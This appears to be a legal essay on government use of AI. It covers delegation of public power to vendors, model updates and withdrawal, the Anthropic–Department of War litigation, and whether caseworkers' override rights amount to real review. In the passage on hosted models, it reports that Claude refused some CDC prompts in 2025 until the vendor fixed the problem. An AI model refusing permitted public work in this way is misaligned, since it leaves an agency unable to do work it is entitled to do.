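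Human minds are also hard to inspect, so courts check whether officials followed a sound procedure. Salem doubts that courts should extend the same tolerance to AI. Agencies have to use people but can choose not to use AI. Officials also swear an oath, and employment and whistleblower protections make it safer for them to speak candidly about how an agency reached its decision.

Salem is right that an agency should not treat a model's account of itself as proof, but he goes too far in suggesting that an agency cannot discover what influences a model. The agency can change the same fact, such as the person's sex, in each of a thousand files and see whether the model's proposals change. Such tests cannot rule out every improper influence, as Amazon found. But nobody can run them on a caseworker, so they would give a court evidence that it seldom has about human decisions. An agency needs enough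 access to the system to run the tests, and has to repeat them when the vendor changes the model.

McMahon did not decide whether the NEH grant cancellations were arbitrary and capricious, a question that might have tested these ideas. Recent emergency orders from the Supreme Court had cast doubt on whether her court could hear such claims about cancelled grants, and the claimants had already won on other grounds. Her findings suggest that the claim would have been strong on the facts. ChatGPT's one-sentence reasons were often obviously absurd, so a judge could reject them without knowing how the model worked. A court would have much less to examine if a system gave only a number, such as 17 hours of care a week.

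### Why lawyers choose other grounds

Most of these systems are hard to challenge as private delegations. The federal doctrine does not apply to the state agencies in Arkansas, Idaho, Michigan and Tennessee, and a federal agency can often respond that an employee makes the final decision. It is much easier to prove that an agency gave no notice or did not explain a cut in benefits.

A due process claim may also bring a better remedy than a delegation claim. It can lead to a hearing, restored benefits or, as in Michigan, money. A successful delegation claim might only require an official to approve each result before it took effect, and the official could leave the algorithm's number unchanged.

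The more familiar grounds have a weakness of their own, which is that an agency can often satisfy the court and keep the system:

| Case | Main defect | What would probably have cured it |
|---|---|---|
| Arkansas home care | The public had no proper notice of the new method | Adopting the same algorithm again after proper notice and comment |
| Idaho care budgets | The formula was unreliable and the state did not explain its results | A tested formula, clearer letters and better appeals |
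| Houston teacher ratings | Teachers could not check their ratings | Enough access to verify them, or other evidence for dismissals |
| Michigan fraud findings | The state took money before hearing from people | Effective notice and a hearing before any penalty |
| Tennessee Medicaid | The state made eligibility errors and denied people fair hearings | Correct eligibility checks, clear notices and prompt hearings |
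| Humanities grants | Officials without authority chose grants on unlawful grounds | Individual decisions by the chair on lawful grounds |

A vendor could keep a great deal of power even after an agency fixed all these problems. If the home-care agency had announced its system properly, tested it, explained each award and offered a prompt appeal, the vendor might still have chosen the penalties for errors. Of these legal theories, only private delegation directly addresses who was entitled to make that choice.

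*Ledgerwood* offers one way to bring such choices into the open, since a state may have to consult the public before it replaces its nurses' judgment with an algorithm. The Arkansas court considered the state's own change of method and did not have to decide whether a vendor's later update would need the same notice, though an update that cut everyone's hours could affect people just as much as the original switch.

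## What if the vendor changes, restricts or withdraws the system?

A vendor's update can change how much help thousands of people get without any official deciding that it should. The closest parallel in existing law is a statute that adopts whichever edition of a private guide is current. Pennsylvania's supreme court struck down such a statute in 2017, but its reasoning applies only partly to AI, because an official can usually still reject what the system proposes. A vendor can also forbid a government to use its system for certain purposes, or stop supplying it. That is not normally an exercise of public power, but it can leave an agency that cannot manage without the system with little real control.

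### How a hosted model changes

A trained model does not change by itself. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a copy of Claude, Anthropic's language model, stays the same while in use on a defence system. Anthropic cannot revise it like ordinary software and has to train a new model to replace it. So if a system begins to treat the same file differently, beyond the small random variation that many language models show, someone has changed the system.

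The vendor of a hosted service usually decides when the system changes, and the biggest change it can make is to switch to a new version. The agency may keep sending files to a product with the same name while a different set of weights produces the answers. The vendor will probably have tested the new version on general tasks such as coding and summarising, but the agency cannot tell from better scores on those tasks what will happen to anyone's care hours.

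The vendor can also rewrite the default instructions or adjust a filter without changing the weights, and customers may not be told. Limits designed for the general public can unintentionally hinder an agency's work. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic and its partners worked to fix the problem, and the court saw no sign that the agency suspected malice or was unhappy with the result. Still, the agency had needed a company's help before it could use the tool for its own work.

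Vendors also retire old versions, because keeping one available ties up computers that could run a newer one. An agency that liked the old version has to accept a replacement by a date the vendor chooses. It also can no longer run the same files through both versions and compare the results, which is the best way to find out what has changed. Version pinning, a contract or technical arrangement that keeps one tested version in use until the government accepts another, helps only while somebody keeps that version running.

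### A law that followed "the most recent edition"

Pennsylvania faced a similar problem with a medical guide. In 1996 its legislature let employers demand an impairment rating for an injured worker who had received total disability benefits for two years. The rating is the percentage of bodily function the worker has lost. A worker rated below 50% moved from total to partial disability, which limited payments to 500 weeks but did not immediately reduce the weekly amount. Doctors had to calculate the rating with "the most recent edition" of a guide by the American Medical Association (AMA).

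Mary Ann Protz hurt her knee in 2007 while working for a school district. According to Midpage, a doctor used the sixth edition of the AMA's guide to rate her impairment at 10%, and the district asked to move her to partial disability. Legislators in 1996 could not have read that edition, because the guide was then in its fourth. Protz argued that the legislators had unlawfully given their power to the AMA. An intermediate court agreed and sent the case back for a new rating under the fourth edition.

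The state supreme court went further in *Protz v. Workers' Compensation Appeal Board*. Wecht (2017), writing for the majority, held that the requirement violated the Pennsylvania constitution, which gives all legislative power to the General Assembly. The AMA had "de facto, unfettered control over a formula" that could end a worker's benefits. The legislature had not told the AMA how to design the formula, so the AMA could have written one under which almost every worker reached 50%, or almost none did. It could also publish new editions as often or as rarely as it chose, and it did not have to hold hearings or give reasons to anyone in Pennsylvania.

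In Wecht's view, lawmakers may adopt a private guide that already exists, because they can read it first. But they may not adopt future changes to it "sight unseen" unless they also set criteria that restrain whoever writes those changes.

Baer (2017) dissented because he did not think the legislature had delegated any lawmaking to the AMA. His view has some merit, since the AMA writes its guide for doctors everywhere, and a legislature that wants ratings to follow current medicine has made its own policy choice. But if a new edition gives a lower percentage for the same damaged knee, some workers lose benefits even though no lawmaker decided to take them away.

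Wickersham explains in *Special Workers' Compensation Alert* that the court struck out the whole section on impairment ratings. In October 2018 the legislature replaced it with a law that named one printing of the sixth edition and lowered the threshold from 50% to 35%. This was the edition Protz had objected to, and a 10% rating would still have put a worker on partial disability. But this time lawmakers could read the guide before they adopted it, and the lower threshold softened its effect on people rated between 35% and 50%.

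### How other courts and agencies handle changing standards

Other states have been more permissive. Oklahoma's supreme court rejected a similar challenge in 2018, according to Claims Journal (2021). The journal also reports that a doctor used the sixth edition to rate Howard Johnson, a Kansas delivery driver who injured his neck in 2015, as 6% impaired.

In *Johnson v. U.S. Food Service* (2021), Johnson argued that the low ratings in the sixth edition of the AMA Guides denied injured workers the adequate remedy that the state constitution promises, according to Midpage's *Johnson v. U.S. Food Service*. The case was not about delegation. Kansas law named the sixth edition, so future editions were not at issue. The Kansas Supreme Court upheld the law by treating the sixth edition as only a guideline and holding that competent medical evidence must always support the impairment percentage,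 as MVP Law's *Kansas Supreme Court Holds AMA Guides, Sixth Edition Constitutional* explains.

A Kansas appeals court applied that requirement in *Garcia v. Tyson* (2022), reversing an award because the doctor's opinion seemed to rest on the guide alone. A similar rule for AI would require a caseworker to have some reason for an award besides the system's figure. That is more than the Supreme Court required of the FCC in *Consumers' Research*.

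When a federal agency formally makes a private standard part of its regulations, it must state the standard's title, date and edition and get approval from the director of the *Federal Register*, the government's daily publication of rules, according to the eCFR, the online text of federal regulations. The approval covers only that edition, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2018): "Future amendments or revisions of the publication are not included." An agency that wants to use the next edition has to change its rule.

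This requirement comes from a regulation about publishing rules, so it does not bind Congress or cover software an agency buys. But it shows that agencies can use private expertise without agreeing in advance to whatever the experts do next.

Some federal rules follow a private body's current standards anyway. The Department of Health and Human Services told the actuaries who certify states' payments to Medicaid insurers to follow the practice standards of the Actuarial Standards Board, the private body that Judge Ho later objected to. In 2015 the board published a standard requiring these payments to cover the insurers' taxes, including a new federal tax from which Congress had exempted the states. Texas and five other states sued because they now had to pay that tax indirectly.

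In *Texas v. Rettig* (2021), the Fifth Circuit upheld the department's rule. It reasoned that an agency may make its approval depend on an outside expert's certificate. It also found that the department had kept the final say because it had reviewed the board's standards and had to approve each state's contracts. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2022. Justice Alito, joined by Justices Thomas and Gorsuch, wrote that a private group had made what was essentially a legislative decision that cost the states hundreds of millions of dollars. The three justices plainly thought the question deserved the Court's attention, though they did not dissent from the refusal.

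The same three justices dissented in *Consumers' Research*, and it takes four to accept a case and five to decide it, so *Rettig* is a better guide than *Protz* to how a federal court would rule. A federal agency that follows a changing outside standard is fairly safe if officials both review the standard and approve the results. An agency that installed a vendor's update without examining it could say only that officials approved the results.

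### An update to the home-care system

Suppose the home-care vendor releases a new version on the first of the month. The agency's rules have not changed, but the new version proposes different hours for 300 of the month's 2,000 people, or 15%. Half of the 300 get four hours a week less than the old version would have proposed, and the other half get four hours more.

The average proposal stays the same, so a manager who watches only the total won't notice the change. After a year, the update has moved 7,200 hours of care a week from 1,800 people to 1,800 others. If most of those who lost hours had spinal injuries and most of those who gained them had dementia, the update would have shifted care from one group to the other, a policy choice that legislators could argue about for months.

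A caseworker who handles 100 files a month would see about 15 of the altered proposals, all unmarked. The screen shows the new figure but not the one the old version would have produced. The caseworker can compare the new figure with the person's previous award, but needs change from year to year, so a drop of four hours may look like an ordinary reassessment.

It is hard to say who made this decision. The vendor's engineers released the new version, perhaps without thinking about home care. The official who signed the contract agreed to accept updates without knowing what they would do. The caseworkers left each figure unchanged.

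The agency's lawyers would say that the caseworkers decided, and they would have a good argument about any single award. A home-care caseworker can change 17 hours to 21, whereas the doctor in Pennsylvania had to use the guide, and a rating below 50% had its legal effect whether or not anyone agreed with it. A federal agency could add that the FCC's silence counted as approval in *Consumers' Research*, so an official who leaves a figure unchanged may also have approved it.

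But the caseworkers decided only what each person would get. Nobody in government decided that people with spinal injuries should generally get less than before. No caseworker could have rejected that change, because each saw one file at a time and did not know about it. This is much like *Protz*, where a private body also rewrote the formula and the state applied it without examining it. The FCC, by contrast, could see when its contractor's estimates changed, and the formula for turning them into a percentage stayed the same.

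An AI update is also harder to examine than a new edition of a book. A worker's lawyer can compare the fourth and sixth editions of the AMA guide and show a judge the page that costs the client money, but the only practical way to compare versions of an AI system is to test them. A vendor may also release several versions a year, whereas the association published only two new editions in the two decades between Pennsylvania's law and the ruling.

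The parallel is weaker in one respect that helps the home-care agency, because the agency accepted updates in a contract. Pennsylvania's legislature had written future editions into a statute, so doctors and officials had no power to refuse them. If the agency can decline an update or end the contract, it has kept some control, provided it hears about the update in time. American courts do not seem to have ruled on such an update yet, although French and EU judges have set limits on algorithms that revise their own criteria.

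### When a vendor limits what the government may do

Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began because Anthropic wanted to restrict how the department used its AI system, Claude. The August ruling by the US District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the undisputed facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department signed an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for this work were looser than its commercial terms. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

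In autumn 2025 the department asked for the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He accepted that the department makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier.

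Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, thought a company should not set such limits. He believed Anthropic was trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, which he thought the president and the American people should control. On 24 February 2026 he gave the company three days to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he would exclude it from defence work as a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which he said he could use to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats the company as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

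Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the exclusion about an hour later and told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with the company.

### What the courts have ruled

Anthropic brought two cases because the department had relied on two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August 2026 that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and due process by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that the exclusion violated the first statute, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a sensitive military system. Lin read this as covering hidden interference, whereas Anthropic had openly insisted on contract terms. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's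 order to contractors. The department remained free to choose another vendor.

The D.C. Circuit reached a different result under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), it refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. On 25 September it upheld the exclusion by two votes to one, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function. Judge Katsas wrote for the majority that the law requires no bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

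Judge Henderson dissented. She thought Congress was concerned with subversion and deceit, and had not meant to cover a contractor that honestly enforces limits the government dislikes. She warned that under the majority's reading, the company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The wording of the two statutes explains much of the conflict, and the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower one. But the courts also disagreed about the government's motive. The D.C. Circuit concluded that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulating AI. Lin had considerable evidence for the opposite conclusion. Hegseth attacked the company's "arrogance" and ideology in his announcement. The day after the formal exclusion, the department's negotiator emailed Anthropic that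 they were "very close" to a deal, which would be odd if the department regarded the company as a threat to national security.

The case is still open. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear it (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. The request was pending on 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably grant it.

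### Could Anthropic alter or disable the model?

The department at first argued that Anthropic might switch Claude off or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it could do neither, and the government did not rebut that evidence. Once a copy was running on the department's systems, the company could not access, alter or shut it down, or see what users typed. It also could not enforce its two restrictions technically, so they were only promises in a contract. The department and the cloud companies that host Claude tested each new version before anyone used it for operations.

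The government then changed its argument. On 17 March 2026 Emil Michael, the department's negotiator, warned in a declaration that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from updates. In a later filing, the government argued that Anthropic could secretly alter a model in advance to reflect "its moral and policy judgments". Lin answered that many defence suppliers could hide something in an update, and that the department had not explained in its records why its own tests would miss it.

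The D.C. Circuit took the risk from updates more seriously. The majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The courts therefore disagreed more about how serious the risk was than about what Anthropic could do.

This argument could help people who challenge AI decisions about benefits. The government itself has argued that a company can use an update to build its own policy views into public work, and an appeals court accepted that this risk could justify excluding a supplier. Someone whose care hours fell after an update could cite both the government's argument and the ruling. The ruling would carry limited weight, however, because the judges were reviewing a defence secretary's assessment of a security risk and did not decide whether anyone had delegated public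 power. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that two of the judges also stressed at the hearing that AI models are unpredictable, which is true of every vendor's models.

The remark about amber also points to a weakness in version pinning. Pennsylvania can use one printing of a medical guide for many years. An agency that kept one AI model that long would have an outdated tool and would eventually have to accept a new version that somebody else had trained.

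The home-care agency is more exposed than the Defense Department because its vendor hosts the model and can replace it at any time. Commercial Claude also has safeguards that can intervene during use, whereas the monitoring in the national security version cannot affect how the model behaves. Lin's findings about Claude on defence systems would therefore not reassure an agency that subscribed to an ordinary hosted service.

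### Should Congress set the limits?

Neither side's solution makes anyone clearly accountable to the public. Anthropic's managers are not elected, and few voters will read its terms of use. The department's solution was to allow any lawful use, which provides little protection if Amodei was right that existing surveillance law did not anticipate AI.

There is a strong argument that Congress should decide instead. The Constitution gives it the power to make rules for the armed forces, and a statute would bind every supplier and every later defence secretary. A contract term lasts only until the government finds a vendor willing to drop it, and Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors to choose from. But Congress may do nothing for years, and in the meantime a supplier's refusal may be one of the few practical limits on a dangerous use. That is a good reason to let companies refuse,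 but their terms are still not a substitute for a law.

### Does withholding a product exercise public power?

Hegseth's complaint about a veto would be weak as a claim of private delegation. In *Roberge*, the neighbours could block a home for elderly people because a city ordinance required their consent. No law made military operations depend on Anthropic's consent. The department could lawfully do the same things with another company's model or with no AI at all.

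A vendor that ruled on individual cases would come closer to sharing in public power than one that only stated in advance what its product is for. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to seek an exception to one of its restrictions. If a contract worked that way, company staff would be judging particular operations as they arose. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any operational role beyond its usage terms. In any case, the department would have been free not to sign.

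That freedom depends on having an alternative. Suppose the home-care vendor closes its service on 30 days' notice, and an assessment without the system takes a caseworker three hours. Twenty caseworkers who each have 120 hours a month for assessments could complete 800 of the month's 2,000 files, and the other 1,200 people would have to wait. The vendor would not have decided how much care they should get, and the state would still owe them that decision. If they went without care, the constitutional fault would be the state's.

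The threat of closure can still weaken the agency's control while the system is running. An agency that could not cope with 1,200 delayed assessments a month would probably accept an update it disliked, even if its contract allowed it to refuse. Several federal agencies stopped using Claude within days of the president's order, presumably because they could use a competing chatbot or do without one. The Defense Department, which had built Claude into its systems, gave itself six months to do the same.

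## Is a right to override enough?

A caseworker's right to override an AI system probably satisfies the private nondelegation doctrine, as long as the caseworker can use it before an award takes effect and for any reason, including simple disagreement. The caseworker does not have to use it often or well. Some statutes on how agencies make decisions are stricter, and making an override catch mistakes reliably takes more than the law requires. The doctrine binds only federal bodies, so we assume for now that a federal agency runs the home-care programme.

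### The case for yes

The best argument that a right to override is enough comes from *Consumers' Research*, where the Supreme Court accepted the FCC's approval of a private company's figures, no matter how readily the agency gave it. A caseworker has the same power over each figure the home-care system proposes. The FCC could approve the company's figures by doing nothing for 14 days, so a caseworker who opens the file seems to do more than the Constitution requires.

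A low override rate is also poor evidence that officials have stopped using their own judgment. If the system were right 99 times out of 100, a careful caseworker would change one figure in 100. If judges treated a low rate as a defect, they would punish the agency for buying accurate software, and managers could satisfy them by telling staff to change a few figures for show.

Senior officials routinely sign decisions that their staff have prepared, and judges would struggle to say how long an official must consider a decision for the signature to be valid.

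The comparison with the FCC holds only if the caseworker's power is as complete as the FCC's was. A caseworker may see the file too late, have no say over the policy behind the figure, know too little to disagree, or almost never disagree.

### When the award takes effect first

An override is most likely to be unconstitutional when it comes after the award. The Fifth Circuit has rejected late review of a private body's enforcement decisions. The D.C. Circuit has done the same where a later reversal could not undo the harm, but the Sixth Circuit has been more tolerant. Due process may also require a hearing before the government takes away a benefit someone already receives.

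Reviewing a decision after it has been made has practical weaknesses too. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents from around the world. Twelve of the laws let people ask for a human to reconsider a fully automated decision. Green objects that this leaves the burden of seeking review on people the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or money to complain, and that a remedy can take a long time.

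Timing is a harder problem for the home-care system, because its figure stands unless a caseworker changes it. The FCC's silence also counted as approval, but the FCC had only one set of figures to consider each quarter, while the home-care agency has 2,000 files a month. If the system turned proposals into awards every evening, many would bind people before any caseworker had opened the file. The agency could avoid this by holding each proposal for a fixed period long enough for caseworkers to get through the queue.

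### Overriding a case but not the policy

A caseworker who can change any person's award may still have no influence over the policy built into the system. The D.C. Circuit dealt with a similar problem in a case about a computer model that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used in the 1980s.

McLouth Steel asked the EPA to remove the sludge from its Michigan furnaces from the list of hazardous wastes. The agency used a model to predict how much contaminants from the sludge would be diluted in groundwater before reaching a well. The predicted levels of lead and cadmium were too high, so the EPA refused. In court, the agency said that the model was only one of many tools and that officials were free to depart from it.

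In *McLouth Steel Products Corporation v. Thomas*, Williams (1988) looked at the officials' record and found that they had departed from the model's predictions in four of about 100 final decisions. In three of those, somebody had entered faulty data. In the fourth, the EPA took a company's waste off the list on condition that the company test every batch with the same model. The officials had never reconsidered how the model turned data about waste into a prediction about wells, and they had told another steel company that its criticisms of the model "will not be entertained".

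Williams therefore treated the model as a binding rule, which the EPA should have opened to public comment. The agency could keep using the model as advice, but only if officials were willing to hear challenges to the model itself.

A home-care caseworker could easily end up in the same position as the EPA's officials. Suppose a file wrongly records that a woman can climb stairs. The caseworker corrects the entry and raises her hours, which counts as an override. But the penalties the vendor set for the system's errors still affect everyone else's award, because they determine whether the system tends to propose too few hours or too many. Even 100 such corrections a month would not change that policy.

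*McLouth* was about a statutory duty to consult the public, and the EPA's model raised no question of private power. An agency may lawfully stop its front-line staff from making policy. *The Automated State* (Engstrom, 2024) gives the example of *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983), in which the Supreme Court upheld a chart that the Social Security Administration had adopted for disability claims. Officials established facts about a person's disability and past work, then looked up the result in the chart, which left them much less room for judgment.

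But the chart was the agency's own, and the agency had published it and taken comments on it. A constitutional problem arises if a company has set the policy and nobody in government can reject it. The home-care agency would be in the FTC's position under the original horseracing law if its contract gave the vendor sole control over the penalties. If the agency's director could order the vendor to change them, the arrangement would probably be constitutional, even if no caseworker could change them.

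A court's decision is harder to predict if the director had that power but did not know the penalties existed. A claimant could argue that the FCC at least knew what it was approving. The government would still be more likely to win a private delegation case, because the Court treats unused authority as real.

### Why agencies prefer to call it advice

Engstrom proposes that courts treat an algorithm as a binding rule if it makes decisions or dictates them to staff, and as advice if staff have a robust way to override it. An override right could free an agency from having to consult the public about the system. The agency benefits even more when the vendor updates the system, because an agency can usually change a rule only by making another rule, so three updates a year could mean three rounds of public comment.

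Agencies therefore have a strong reason to give caseworkers a formal right to override the AI, even if no one expects them to use it. *McLouth* should make it harder to rely on such a right, because the D.C. Circuit looked mainly at how officials had used the EPA's model and gave little weight to what the agency said about it.

Courts also disagree about whether an agency can bind its front-line staff to a policy without public comment. Haim (2024), in *The Administrative State and Artificial Intelligence*, explains that some courts always require public comment, while others allow agencies to act without it if senior officials can authorise exceptions or if people can contest the policy later. Haim prefers the second approach because it lets agencies treat similar people alike. This helps in home care, where two caseworkers might award very different hours on the same facts. But the approach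 depends on senior officials understanding the policy well enough to know when to make an exception, and with a vendor's system they may not.

### Deciding without considering the evidence

An official who can reject a figure may still have no good basis for doing so, because the screen shows little besides the figure. The leading case on officials who decide without knowing enough came from a long dispute over the Kansas City stockyards. In 1933 the secretary of agriculture cut the maximum rates that firms there could charge for selling farmers' livestock. The firms sued, arguing that they had not received the "full hearing" that a statute required.

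In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the U.S. Supreme Court held that firms challenging rates set by the Secretary of Agriculture were entitled to try to prove that he had decided without hearing or reading the evidence. The secretary's own account of the procedure did not settle the matter. When the Court refused to rehear a later stage of the case in 1938, it restated the principle that the officer who decides "must consider and appraise the evidence". Subordinates may gather and summarise the evidence, but the official cannot simply sign their conclusion.

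A claimant could use the 1936 decision to argue that a caseworker who has seen only "17 hours" has not considered any evidence. But that decision rested on a statute that required a hearing, so it does not cover every official who approves a document. It would apply more naturally to the official who hears an appeal than to the caseworker who makes the first award.

The other difficulty is proof. When the firms' case went back for trial, their lawyers questioned the secretary about how he had studied the record, which had 1,340 printed pages and thousands of pages of exhibits. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Supreme Court ruled that the trial judge should not have allowed this, just as lawyers may not question a judge about how he reached a verdict. The Court assumed that senior officials are people of "conscience and intellectual discipline". Officials still had a duty to consider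 the evidence, but the ruling made it very hard to show that they had neglected it.

Software may make it easier to show that a caseworker approved a decision without reviewing the evidence. A case-management system can record when the caseworker opened a file, which documents they looked at and how soon the approval followed. With those records, a claimant could show that nobody had opened the nurse's report, without having to question the caseworker. Judges might still regard this as prying into an official's thinking, but the 1941 decision was about interrogating the decision-maker, and checking a computer log is much less intrusive.

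### Independent judgment in government purchasing

Federal contracting rules go further than *Morgan*. The official who chooses the winning bid may use other people's analysis, but the choice must represent that official's "independent judgment", and the official must put the reasons in writing. Regulators are overhauling these rules, so the wording may change.

Tillipman's *Abdicated Judgment* describes a hypothetical understaffed official who asks an AI tool to rate contract bids. The tool produces a 50-page report that recommends a winner, and the official adopts it after finding no obvious mistakes. When a losing bidder sues, the government can show the court what the tool concluded but cannot explain why a better technical design was worth a higher price.

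Officials have always relied on teams of evaluators, and courts do not expect them to repeat the team's work. But Tillipman sees an important difference between human evaluators and a vendor's tool. An official can ask a human evaluator to explain or reconsider a rating, whereas the tool's licence may deny the agency the information it would need to question its output. The tool can also produce so many tables and narratives that the file looks unusually thorough, although nobody in the agency could defend the analysis.

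Tillipman wants these tools to give readable reasons, follow the criteria the agency announced, and connect each conclusion to the content of a bid. Officials should be able to question and reject the substance of the results, not just edit the wording. That is sensible, but a court may struggle to tell whether an official has really questioned the results. An official could ask the same tool to write a page of independent-sounding reasons, and the page might satisfy a judge who saw only the documents.

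These duties come from statutes and regulations, so breaking them does not in itself violate the Constitution. A federal home-care agency would have a general duty to explain its decisions but no express rule about independent judgment. The constitutional risk is a denial of due process. If a caseworker cannot find out why the system proposed 17 hours, the recipient probably cannot either, and may have no fair way to contest the figure.

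### Officials who almost never disagree

After *Consumers' Research*, a very low override rate does not by itself violate the private nondelegation doctrine. It can still help a claimant under other law. It helped McLouth Steel that the EPA had departed from its model only four times, and the D.C. Circuit's rule against rubber-stamping may help people whose cases Congress entrusted to an agency.

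A claimant would also have to overcome the presumption that officials do their duty. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, applied a strong version of it in *Albathani v. Immigration and Naturalization Service* (2003). Marwan Albathani, who had fled Lebanon, claimed that Hezbollah had beaten and threatened him. An immigration judge did not believe he had been persecuted and ordered him deported. A single member of the Board of Immigration Appeals upheld the result in standard wording, without giving reasons.

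The same board member later decided more than 50 cases in one day, about one every ten minutes over nine hours. The court conceded that nobody could review the record of Albathani's hearing in ten minutes. But it refused to infer "from these numbers alone" that the board was not doing its job, and noted that courts also use one-line rulings to cope with heavy caseloads. The court said that proof the board was systematically breaking its own rules would have made it "a different case".

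The court's caution was partly justified. The caseload figures came from the Los Angeles Times' *Speedier Rate of Deportation Rulings Assailed* (2003), and the Justice Department objected that decisions were dated when the board posted them, which might not be when a member decided them. But board members privately acknowledged that some of them were deciding as many as 50 cases a day.

A person whose care hours fell would have a better claim than Albathani. People who already receive care have a protected interest in keeping it, while Albathani had no constitutional right to an appeal inside the agency. An immigration judge had also heard his evidence and given reasons before the board member saw the file. In the home-care programme, the caseworker's few minutes with a file may be the only time a person looks at it.

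### How well people review algorithms

Green sorted the 41 policies by how much they require of the human reviewer. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, a restriction an agency can avoid by having someone click a button. Fourteen emphasize that officials keep their discretion. The other seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. None of those seven defines the term precisely, but together they suggest that reviewers must be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh other information.

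Green concluded that most of the research gave little reason to expect human oversight to work. People tend to defer to automated systems, which psychologists call automation bias. They may miss a problem because the system did not flag it, or follow bad advice despite evidence that it is wrong. In one London trial of live face recognition, police officers judged the system's matches correct three times as often as they were. In Detroit, police arrested Robert Williams because of a plainly mistaken face-recognition match, and he spent 30 hours in jail.

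Some officials override algorithms often but make matters worse. American judges regularly reject a risk score's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, which keeps more people in jail. Judges have also treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. In experiments, people usually misjudged when to depart from an algorithm's advice, even though the advice made their predictions more accurate overall.

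Human reviewers do sometimes correct an algorithm's errors. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners see a score for the risk that a child will end up in care, and then decide whether to send someone to investigate. A 2020 evaluation found that they overrode many of the algorithm's errors. A person can know things that are missing from the data. Haim gives the example of a family that has just moved from another state and so has no local record, which an algorithm may treat as a sign of low risk.

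All of these studies are several years old. They mostly tested forecasts, risk scores and face recognition, so they do not show how a caseworker would respond to a current language model that gives a fluent argument for its figure. The explanation might help the caseworker spot a mistake, or it might make a bad proposal more convincing.

The override rate alone cannot show whether review is working. Haim describes a risk tool that Immigration and Customs Enforcement adopted to reduce the number of people it detained, but its officers kept overriding the tool in favour of detention. To reduce overrides, the agency changed the tool to recommend detention more often. The rate fell because the recommendations now matched the officers' views more often, and the people facing detention were worse off.

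### What 4.2 minutes can achieve

Suppose the home-care agency moves most of its caseworkers to other duties and keeps 140 hours a month for reviewing the system's proposals. That leaves 4.2 minutes for each of the 2,000 files, while a full assessment takes three hours.

Suppose also that 8% of the proposals, or 160 a month, are wrong, and that the reviewers correct a fifth of those. They would fix 32, and the agency would issue the other 128 as awards. That makes 1,536 wrong awards a year, even though an official had the power to change each one.

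Reviewers can also replace correct proposals with wrong ones. If they did this to 46 of the 1,840 correct figures, or 2.5%, there would be 174 wrong awards a month, more than with no review. The override rate would be 3.9%, which a court might take as a sign of healthy independence.

In general, let *e* be the share of proposals that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong proposals that reviewers correct, and *s* the share of correct proposals that they spoil. Review reduces errors only if *e* × *c* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *s*. With these figures, reviewers add more errors than they remove if they spoil more than about 1.7% of the correct proposals. This threshold falls as the system becomes more accurate.

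The agency could use the same 140 hours differently. Suppose 400 of the proposals would reduce someone's care, and these include 100 of the 160 errors. If reviewers looked only at those files, they would have 21 minutes for each and might correct three-fifths of the errors. Or they could reassess a small random sample from scratch, without seeing the system's figure.

| Use of 140 hours | Files reviewed | Time per file | Errors corrected | Errors left |
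|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every proposal | 2,000 | 4.2 minutes | 32 | 128 |
| Only proposals that cut care | 400 | 21 minutes | 60 | 100 |
| Full reassessment of a random sample | 46 | 3 hours | About 4 | About 156 |

The random sample corrects very few awards, but it is the best of the three for examining the policy behind the system. After a year the agency would have about 550 independent assessments to compare with the system's proposals. If caseworkers consistently awarded more hours than the system to people with spinal injuries, a manager would see a pattern that no individual reviewer could notice. An agency with enough staff should therefore do some of both.

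### What would make an override effective

A right to override does little if using it is more trouble than agreeing. Haim notes that agencies may require a supervisor's consent or a written explanation before staff depart from an algorithm. These rules can discourage careless overrides, but they also discourage good ones. If an explanation took 20 minutes to write, each override would take as much time as nearly five other files. An agency could ask for a short reason whether the caseworker agrees or disagrees, so that agreeing is no longer easier.

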